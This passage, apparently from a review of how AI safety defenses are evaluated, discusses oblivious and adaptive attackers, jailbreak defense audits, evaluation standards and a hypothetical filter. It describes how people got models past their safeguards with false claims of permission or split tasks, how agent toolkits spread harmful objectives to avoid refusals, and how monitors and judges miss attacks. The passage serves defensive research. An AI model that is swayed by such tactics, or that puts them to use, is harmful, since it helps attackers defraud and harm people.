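*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that monitors network traffic for intrusions. Outsiders don't have the software's parameters and usually can't query it, so the most practical attacks are simple changes to the traffic, made without any knowledge of the model. If so, a resource-intensive defense against gradient attacks brings little benefit.

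This is a good argument against testing only with gradient attacks, but attackers can adapt without gradients. The search that beat MELON used only the agent's responses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) counters the same argument on the grounds that an attacker could run a search similar to GCG, but make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who computes gradients on their own computer leaves no record of it in the victim's system.

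There is now some direct evidence of how attackers treat language models. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published *Keep going bro you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs and other files from people using AI tools for hacking and fraud. The hackers had accidentally exposed this material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

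Most of them got past the models' safeguards without any sophisticated technique, by saying that they had permission, owned the equipment, or were working on a hacking contest or bug bounty program. Google's threat-intelligence team has also seen attackers pose as students in hacking contests, according to Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*.

In one case in the Talos report, someone wanted to send mass emails to old address lists, and the model warned that this was close to phishing. The person then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of their own website. The model accepted this without evidence and dropped its objection.

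The logs support testing with unsophisticated requests, because many safeguards evidently failed against them. But they don't show that attackers can't do more, since someone who succeeds with a false claim of permission has no reason to try anything harder. If developers fixed that weakness, some attackers would look for another. The logs also came from people who made mistakes, so they probably underrepresent careful attackers.

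Some of these people were already adapting in simple ways, such as splitting a risky task across several sessions or describing it in neutral terms to avoid refusals. One switched from a model that kept refusing to an uncensored model, which did the work. A benchmark that sends one model one prompt at a time would miss both the split tasks and the change of model.

### Casual misuse and serious attacks

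A cheap filter can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Suppose a share $q$ of attackers adapt to the defense. Let $s_o$ and $s_a$ be the success rates of oblivious and adaptive attackers, and $h_o$ and $h_a$ the average harm from a success. The expected harm per attacker is then

$$(1-q)\,s_o h_o + q\,s_a h_a.$$

A test with an oblivious attacker measures only $s_o$. This is enough to estimate the harm only if the second term is small.

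Suppose 1% of attackers adapt, and a filter lets through 5% of the oblivious ones and 90% of the adaptive ones. Out of 10,000 attackers, 495 oblivious and 90 adaptive ones succeed. If every success does the same harm, the adaptive attackers cause about 15% of the total, so a static test covers most of the problem. This might be the case for a filter against crude insults. If each adaptive success does 100 times as much harm as an oblivious one, adaptive attackers cause about 95% of the total, and a static test measures very little of it. Filters meant to prevent help with weapons or theft from a company's email are closer to this case.

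A stronger defense may also not be worth using if it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that even a small loss may be unacceptable if attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm.

### Patches and account bans

A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak it has found, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and ban accounts that repeatedly trigger its safeguards. Most tests keep the defense fixed and let the attacker fail as often as the budget allows, so they can overstate the danger from an attacker who needs many tries.

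Suppose each attempt has a chance $s$ of success, and each failure has a chance $b$ of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

$$\frac{s}{s+b(1-s)}.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. But an attacker who uses ten accounts, each until it is banned, has an 84% chance, so bans help much more if new accounts are hard to get.

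The value of patching depends on how quickly the company notices an attack, and there is little public data on that. The first success comes before the patch, and an attacker may have sent the same email to thousands of people by the time the company issues the patch.

Neither measure protects a model that people run on their own computers. Pratap and colleagues point out that local models lack the moderation and abuse detection that hosted services provide.

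### Shared attacks, automation and leaked secrets

Most attackers may be casual, but they can use attacks that someone else developed. In June 2026, the security company ZeroFox reported in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* that a user of a criminal forum had described cheap jailbreak prompts for sale through Telegram channels and bots. That is only one anonymous claim, but free jailbreaks are easy to find. Pratap and colleagues collected prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord.

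Someone who pastes in a shared jailbreak prompt may know nothing about the defense and ignore how it responds, yet the prompt may have come from another person's long adaptive search. Sharing raises $s_o$ in the formula for expected harm after the test is over. A static benchmark can't include a jailbreak that someone later develops against the tested defense, even if thousands of oblivious users will eventually have a copy.

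Automation also makes it easier to adapt attacks. *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (2023) notes that earlier adaptive attacks on watermarks for image classifiers were designed by hand and didn't scale. In its method for image watermarks, a person chooses only the general type of attack, and an optimizer finds the settings. The agents in *Claudini* went further and wrote the attack algorithms themselves.

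Criminals are also automating their attacks. Cisco Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialized AI agents. No agent had the whole objective, so each request looked fairly harmless, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused. Talos expects such toolkits to spread, partly because AI agents can improve them by analyzing logs of earlier attacks.

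In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that defenders can't rely on secrecy to stop attackers from adapting, because the design may leak. Kerckhoffs objected to relying on secrecy for the same reason.

The 2024 watermark survey cites a design whose rules remained hard to infer even when attackers could query the detector without limit. But an attacker may succeed without knowing a defense's design. In the MELON experiment, keeping the design secret would have prevented only a fifth of the successful attacks. *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* argues that adaptive tests are useful even for a secret watermark, because a watermark that resists adaptive attackers should also resist non-adaptive ones.

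### What a test with off-the-shelf attacks can establish

If a defense fails against an oblivious attacker, an adaptive attacker with the same access should do at least as well, because someone who knows the defense can still use the public attacks.

In their August 2026 audit of six jailbreak defenses, including SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, Pratap and colleagues deliberately used prompts that nobody had optimized against the defenses. They argue that if a defense's basic assumption fails against prompts already in circulation, its designers can't defend it by claiming that it resists adaptive attacks. Before looking at the data, they wrote down what each defense assumed and what results to expect if the assumption was false.

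A perplexity filter, for instance, assumes that jailbreaks are improbable text. The prompts in the audit were fluent, and the filter's perplexity check flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. Another defense, Semantic Smoothing, rewrites a prompt in several ways and takes a vote on the results. It assumes that rewriting will disrupt the attack but preserve the meaning of ordinary requests. The jailbreaks in the audit worked through their meaning, which rewriting is meant to preserve, and they succeeded 16.0% of the time with the defense and 13.3% without it.

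The audit also tested a monitor that reads the whole conversation after every turn. The attacks spread a harmful goal over four turns and succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so the conversations it flagged were slightly less likely to contain a successful attack than the ones it didn't. Its designers had reported a 93% defense success rate on their own benchmark, but they hadn't specified exactly when the monitor should stop a conversation. Pratap and colleagues had to supply their own rule, which may explain some of the difference.

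Abad and colleagues also showed that existing attacks can expose weak backdoor defenses. They tested 16 defenses against five published attacks. On ImageNet photos, only one defense, Metasift, blocked the backdoors while keeping the model accurate. Schwinn and colleagues similarly report that later evaluations of image classifiers exposed flaws in most defenses that had no proof of robustness, often using standard attacks that were available when the defenses were published. In those cases, the designers could have found the flaws without inventing new attacks.

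A good result against oblivious attacks is much harder to interpret. In the audit, Self-Denoised Smoothing, which hides parts of the prompt and asks the model to fill them in, halved the attack success rate against IBM's Granite 4.1, from 56% to 28%. The rate against Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%, though that increase could be chance. The drop on Granite is evidence that the defense works there against the 100 prompts used and prompts much like them, but it isn't evidence about prompts written with the defense in mind.

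The other four models refused all 100 single-turn prompts even without a defense. If those prompts were a random sample of some larger collection, we could be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the collection would work, but that limit would not apply to other kinds of attack. When the harmful goal was spread over four turns, attacks on the same four models succeeded between 5.0% and 75.7% of the time even with the monitor running, with the highest rate on DeepSeek-r1. The attacker was still oblivious and had only switched to a different type of attack.

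## Proposed standards for adaptive evaluation

Researchers, public bodies and a nonprofit have proposed standards for testing defenses, because off-the-shelf attacks reveal little about how well a defense would withstand an attacker who studies it. Nearly all of these standards are advisory, and they differ on how much knowledge and how many resources the attacker should have.

### A checklist for image classifiers

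In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for people who design or review defenses against adversarial examples. Under its most important items, an evaluator should:

- state a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defense works
- attack the complete defense, with attacks redesigned to suit it
- report accuracy without an attack, and show how the success rate changes as the attacker's limit rises
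- release the code and the exact model tested, with a one-line command for running it

Other items check the attack itself. An evaluator with a new attack should first run it on a defense that others have already broken, or on one built to be weak. If the attack fails there, its failure against the new defense is little evidence that the defense works. If a defense makes random choices, the evaluator should fix them and confirm that the attack then works. The evaluator can also add random noise to each image at least 10,000 times. Noise should fool the classifier less often than a white-box attack does, so if noise does better, something is wrong with the attack.

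Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have revealed flaws in evaluations they knew about, so the list was bound to fit the failures known in early 2019. Failures discovered later are a fairer test of the list.

| Checklist item | Published test that fell short |
| --- | --- |
| With very large changes to the image, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing | The error-correcting-codes defense kept nearly 40% accuracy, when guessing would give about 10% |
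| Doubling the number of attack steps should not raise the success rate | The main attacks on the ensemble-diversity defense stopped after ten steps, and longer ones did far better |
| The attack should target the whole defense | The adaptive attack on mixup inference averaged the results of several weak attacks |
| The evaluation should focus on the strongest attacks | The main results for TAR, a defense against fine-tuning, averaged 28 attacks, including two that largely broke it |
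| The attack should work on a similar model without the defense | The attacks on RETA, a prompt-injection defense, succeeded only 14% of the time on undefended Llama-3.1-8B |

A reviewer who checked only some of the items could still have missed these problems. In the original evaluation of the error-correcting-codes defense, accuracy fell as the attacker's limit rose, which is one of the results the checklist asks for. The adaptive attack on mixup inference beat the oblivious one, as it should, but was still far too weak. Carlini and colleagues warn in the first item of their checklist against following it mindlessly. They write that a useless defense could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defenses of the time, such as Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not.

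Some of the checks don't carry over to language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always win, so if the attack fails, there is a mistake in the test. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that even unlimited attacks on language models often failed without a lot of human effort, so a failed attack on a language model is much weaker evidence of a mistake. But evaluators can still check that an attack works on the undefended model. This check would have ruled out AgentDojo's fixed attack as a test of defenses for GPT-5 Mini, since the attack never worked on that model.

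### Standard attacks and leaderboards

The checklist leaves evaluators to design their own attacks. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four existing kinds of attack into AutoAttack, a suite that needs no manual tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank image classifiers. Running the same attacks on every model makes the results easy to compare and reproduce. According to Schwinn and colleagues, such leaderboards also excluded defenses that are hard to test reliably, including those that make random choices or block gradients.

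AutoAttack searches for new changes to images that fool each model, but its search method is fixed and designers know it in advance. A designer who keeps adjusting a defense until its score improves may end up with one that disrupts only AutoAttack. If 1 in 20 adjustments disrupts AutoAttack without making the model more robust, a designer who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and the resulting score will be reproducible but misleading.

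Carlini and colleagues had already warned against testing a defense with the attack used to train it. Even if that attack was once the strongest available, it probably isn't the strongest against a defense tuned to stop it. Their example is the Fast Gradient Sign attack, which changes an image in a single step. Its inventors designed it to illustrate a property of neural networks, not to test defenses. Many defenses stop it almost perfectly, some only by masking gradients.

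A standard suite of attacks is good for exposing weak defenses, but a defense that scores well still needs to be tested with an attack written for it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defenses that AutoAttack, one such suite, had only partly broken.

### Human testers and automated judges

Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models after breaking twelve defenses. They consider resistance to automated attacks necessary but not sufficient, and they don't want designers to treat beating those attacks as the goal. They also found that many defenses stop nearly every attack in a public benchmark but offer little resistance to new ones.

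They recommend that AI companies also use human testers and tell them about every defense in the system. They withheld this information from contestants in their own contest, so the result would have been hard to interpret if fewer contestants had succeeded.

Academic researchers rarely have the money for such a contest. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, because its designer is often best placed to find its weaknesses. They also recommend publishing the code and giving outsiders an easy way to interact with the defense. Following this advice might have exposed the flaw in MELON, because anyone who knows about its second, summarizing run can try writing an instruction that applies only in the first.

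Nasr and colleagues also warn that automated judges are unreliable, because a judge is a model that an attack can fool. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that if a defense filters outputs in much the same way as the judge scores them, it can get a nearly perfect score even though both miss the same harmful outputs. Similarly, in Deep and colleagues' chatbot test, neither the filter nor the scoring detected encoded secrets.

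These recommendations don't specify how much computing power an attacker should be allowed. Nasr and colleagues wouldn't call a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. But a company deciding whether to install a filter also needs to know how much computing an attack takes, because a day on a cluster may be more than most of its attackers would use.

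### A protocol for limits outside the model

Systems such as CaMeL and Progent need different tests, because rewording an injection doesn't change which actions the surrounding code permits. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for them. Its rule about knowledge is brief: "The attacker knows the policy." The attacker then tries to:

- optimize the text of an injection against the deployed system
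- get untrusted data labeled as trusted
- trick the user into approving a harmful action
- extract information through side channels

The evaluator reports how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete, how much extra work the defense adds, and how often the system asks the user for approval. The frequency of approval requests matters because a system could stop most attacks in a test just by asking about every action.

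The side-channel tests could have revealed the leaks that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. The protocol might not have caught the attack in which a planted bill named the attacker's account, because paying a bill was a permitted action. Narisetty and colleagues plan to study attacks that use only permitted actions, but the protocol's list doesn't include them.

The protocol is a nonbinding proposal by authors at LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same approach. Their test of Progent covered only a small part of the protocol. It used eight user tasks from each of three categories, while AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. They did not try to optimize the attack automatically or look for side channels.

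### Government guidance

The current edition of NIST's guidelines on attacks against machine learning, published in March 2025, states in its section on adversarial examples that mitigations "need to be evaluated against strong adaptive attacks." It notes that researchers have often tested defenses against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks later broke those defenses. It refers readers to existing research for the details of a good test.

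NIST discusses adaptive attacks under white-box testing, as a case where the attacker's "knowledge of the mitigations" is "explicitly tracked". This covers attackers who know the defense but doesn't mention those who only see its responses. Someone who read it narrowly could leave out an automated search like the one that beat MELON without any information about MELON. The requirement also doesn't define "strong", so the designers of some of the defenses broken in 2020 could have believed they had met it.

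NIST calls the guidelines voluntary. In May 2026, the OECD's policy database still listed the March 2025 edition, in an entry titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute published voluntary principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025. Under these principles, a developer should state what its safeguards have to achieve and against whom, collect evidence that they achieve it, and plan to reassess them after release. A developer who followed the principles would at least have to describe the attacker, and many published tests include no such description.

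The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to carry out adversarial testing. Signing the accompanying code of practice is voluntary, and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. This would expose weaknesses in a defense like TAR only if the developer tried hard enough to break it, since TAR's designers had run 28 fine-tuning attacks of their own.

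GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds "no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards are effective" and makes seven recommendations for developing one.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which accompanied its leaderboard in July 2026, is much more specific about which attacks a model should resist. Timm and colleagues based it on the leaderboard's 67 jailbreak techniques. Of these, 23 are ways to present a harmful request, such as role-play or completing a document. Another 21 strengthen the attack, for example by giving the model a persona, 17 encode or otherwise transform the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must prevent every known or easily found version of these jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty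 weapons.

Like the leaderboard, the standard excludes "dynamic" methods, which adapt to the target's responses, so it covers only oblivious attackers. Another language model may rewrite the attack beforehand, but without access to the target's replies. The follow-up messages are also fixed in advance.

Tests like these would probably have caught DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure against an unchanged jailbreak from social media. They would have missed the weakness in Anthropic's classifiers that Boundary Point Jailbreaking exploited, because that method is dynamic.

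The standard could also become less informative as developers respond to it. Timm and colleagues suggest generating millions of combinations of these techniques to help developers improve safeguards. This could make models safer, but new combinations from the same generator would then be a weak test, just as AutoAttack is a weak test of a defense tuned to stop it. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard regularly and to consider dynamic attacks in later versions. To stay useful, the test would need to include some attacks that developers haven't trained on.

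Nobody has to meet the standard yet, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it for public contracts. It would be more useful for excluding weak models than for approving strong ones, and FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure.

### Whether outsiders will keep testing defenses

Most of these standards depend on someone seriously trying to break the defense, which designers have often failed to do. Schwinn and colleagues note that outside researchers broke more than 50 defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. In 2025 they predicted that this was unlikely to happen again with language models. The models are expensive to run and the attacks were inefficient, so many researchers would lack the resources or incentive to test other people's defenses.

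Outsiders have nevertheless tested quite a few defenses since then. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve, Zhan and colleagues eight, and Pratap and colleagues six. The largest of these studies supports the point about cost, since it involved three leading AI companies and a contest with more than 500 people. But Derya and Sunar broke JBShield on their own, using one model and 100 harmful requests. *Claudini* also shows that software agents can now do some of the expert work. Nobody has counted what share of language-model defenses outsiders test, so it's unclear whether the rate is lower than it was for image classifiers.

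Schwinn and colleagues also want tests with simpler goals. A typical jailbreak test needs a varied set of harmful requests, an attack that optimizes some measurable substitute for harm, and an AI judge to score the replies. Each can introduce errors. It would be easier to test whether an attack can make a model use a slur, because a program can check the output for particular words.

They also propose training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, so if an attack doesn't find one, the search was too weak, whereas a failed jailbreak could mean either a weak search or a robust model. *Claudini* shows that simple goals can also be good for comparing attacks, since checking whether a model had printed one particular word required no judge.

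A simple test can miss what real attackers do. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people got past most leading models just by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Real attackers may also have to get past filters and account monitoring. A simple test is therefore better for comparing attack algorithms than for deciding whether a product is safe to release.

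Another of their recommendations could hinder adaptive testing. They want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code or don't belong to an established benchmarking framework. They still consider adaptive attacks crucial, but an attack written for one defense usually won't belong to any framework. Requiring only public code would make more sense, since that is enough for others to repeat the attack.

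### Whether progress can be measured

Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic. The title of their paper says that research on attacks and defenses for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress". They point out that after a decade, researchers still hadn't made image classifiers robust to small changes in pixels, even though they could define that problem exactly. Harmful text has no exact definition, and the attacker can write anything. Companies also change their models without announcing it. If a jailbreak stops working, outsiders may not know whether the model became more robust or the company just blocked that prompt.

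They accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, but they see hardly any improvement in worst-case security, because most models still produce harmful output under some attack. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the study that broke twelve defenses, so the two papers aren't independent assessments of the field.

Timm and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are still imperfect but much more robust than those on earlier models, after more than a year of work on layered defenses. The UK AI Security Institute found that the time its testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. A model that takes seven hours to jailbreak isn't secure in the worst case, but it will stop many people who would only try for ten minutes.

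The resources an attack requires are therefore a useful measure of progress, though they depend on the tools attackers have. For example, Gray Swan's newer automated attacker made Claude Fable 5.1 look much weaker than the older one had, even though the model had not changed. To show that safeguards have improved, testers should use the same up-to-date attacks on the old and new models.

Progress is easier to measure for agents. Rando and colleagues agree that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, because a program can check whether the agent sent a particular email. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, for example, CaMeL stopped every attack by an adaptive attacker that sometimes got past PIGuard. CaMeL was clearly better against this attacker, but the agent completed considerably fewer tasks.

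Rando and colleagues don't want researchers to give up on poorly defined problems. Showing that a real product can cause serious harm is worthwhile even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. But they want researchers to state in their papers whether they are studying a real-world danger or trying to advance scientific understanding. For advancing scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, much as Schwinn and colleagues do.

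### A reporting table for an invented defense

Whichever standard evaluators follow, they can describe the attacker in a short table. For example, a company develops a hypothetical filter called Postern that removes planted instructions from emails before an AI assistant reads them. The company finalizes the filter, then tests it on 100 tasks. In each task, the assistant must carry out a user's request and reads an email written by the attacker.

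| | Fixed benchmark | Automated search | Informed experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's goal | Make the assistant forward a private email to an outside address | Same | Same |
| Knowledge of Postern | None | None | Full design and code |
| Access | Can send the user an email | Can also practise on an account with the same product | Same as the search, plus Postern's parameters |
| Feedback | None | The assistant's replies and actions | Replies, actions and Postern's internal scores |
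| Attempts per task | 1 | Up to 200 | Up to 200 |
| Computing budget | $5 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Human hours | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Order of play | Attacks written before Postern | Attacks written after Postern | Attacks written after Postern |
| Tasks with at least one successful attack, without Postern | 30 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Tasks with at least one successful attack, with Postern | 2 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

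The company should also report how Postern affects ordinary work. For example, when nobody is attacking, the assistant might complete 85 of 100 tasks without the filter and 81 with it.

If the company published only the first column, it could truthfully report a 2% attack success rate. But the benchmark's attacks worked on only 30 tasks even without Postern, and they came from someone who had never seen Postern. The last column shows that experts with 40 hours and $2,500 can succeed on at least 78 of the tasks. Better attackers might succeed on more.

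The experts succeeded on 37 more tasks than the automated search, but the table can't show how much of that difference came from knowing the design, because they also had Postern's parameters and internal scores, a larger budget and 38 more hours of human work. To measure how much keeping the design secret would help, the company would have to run another test that changes only whether the attacker knows the design.
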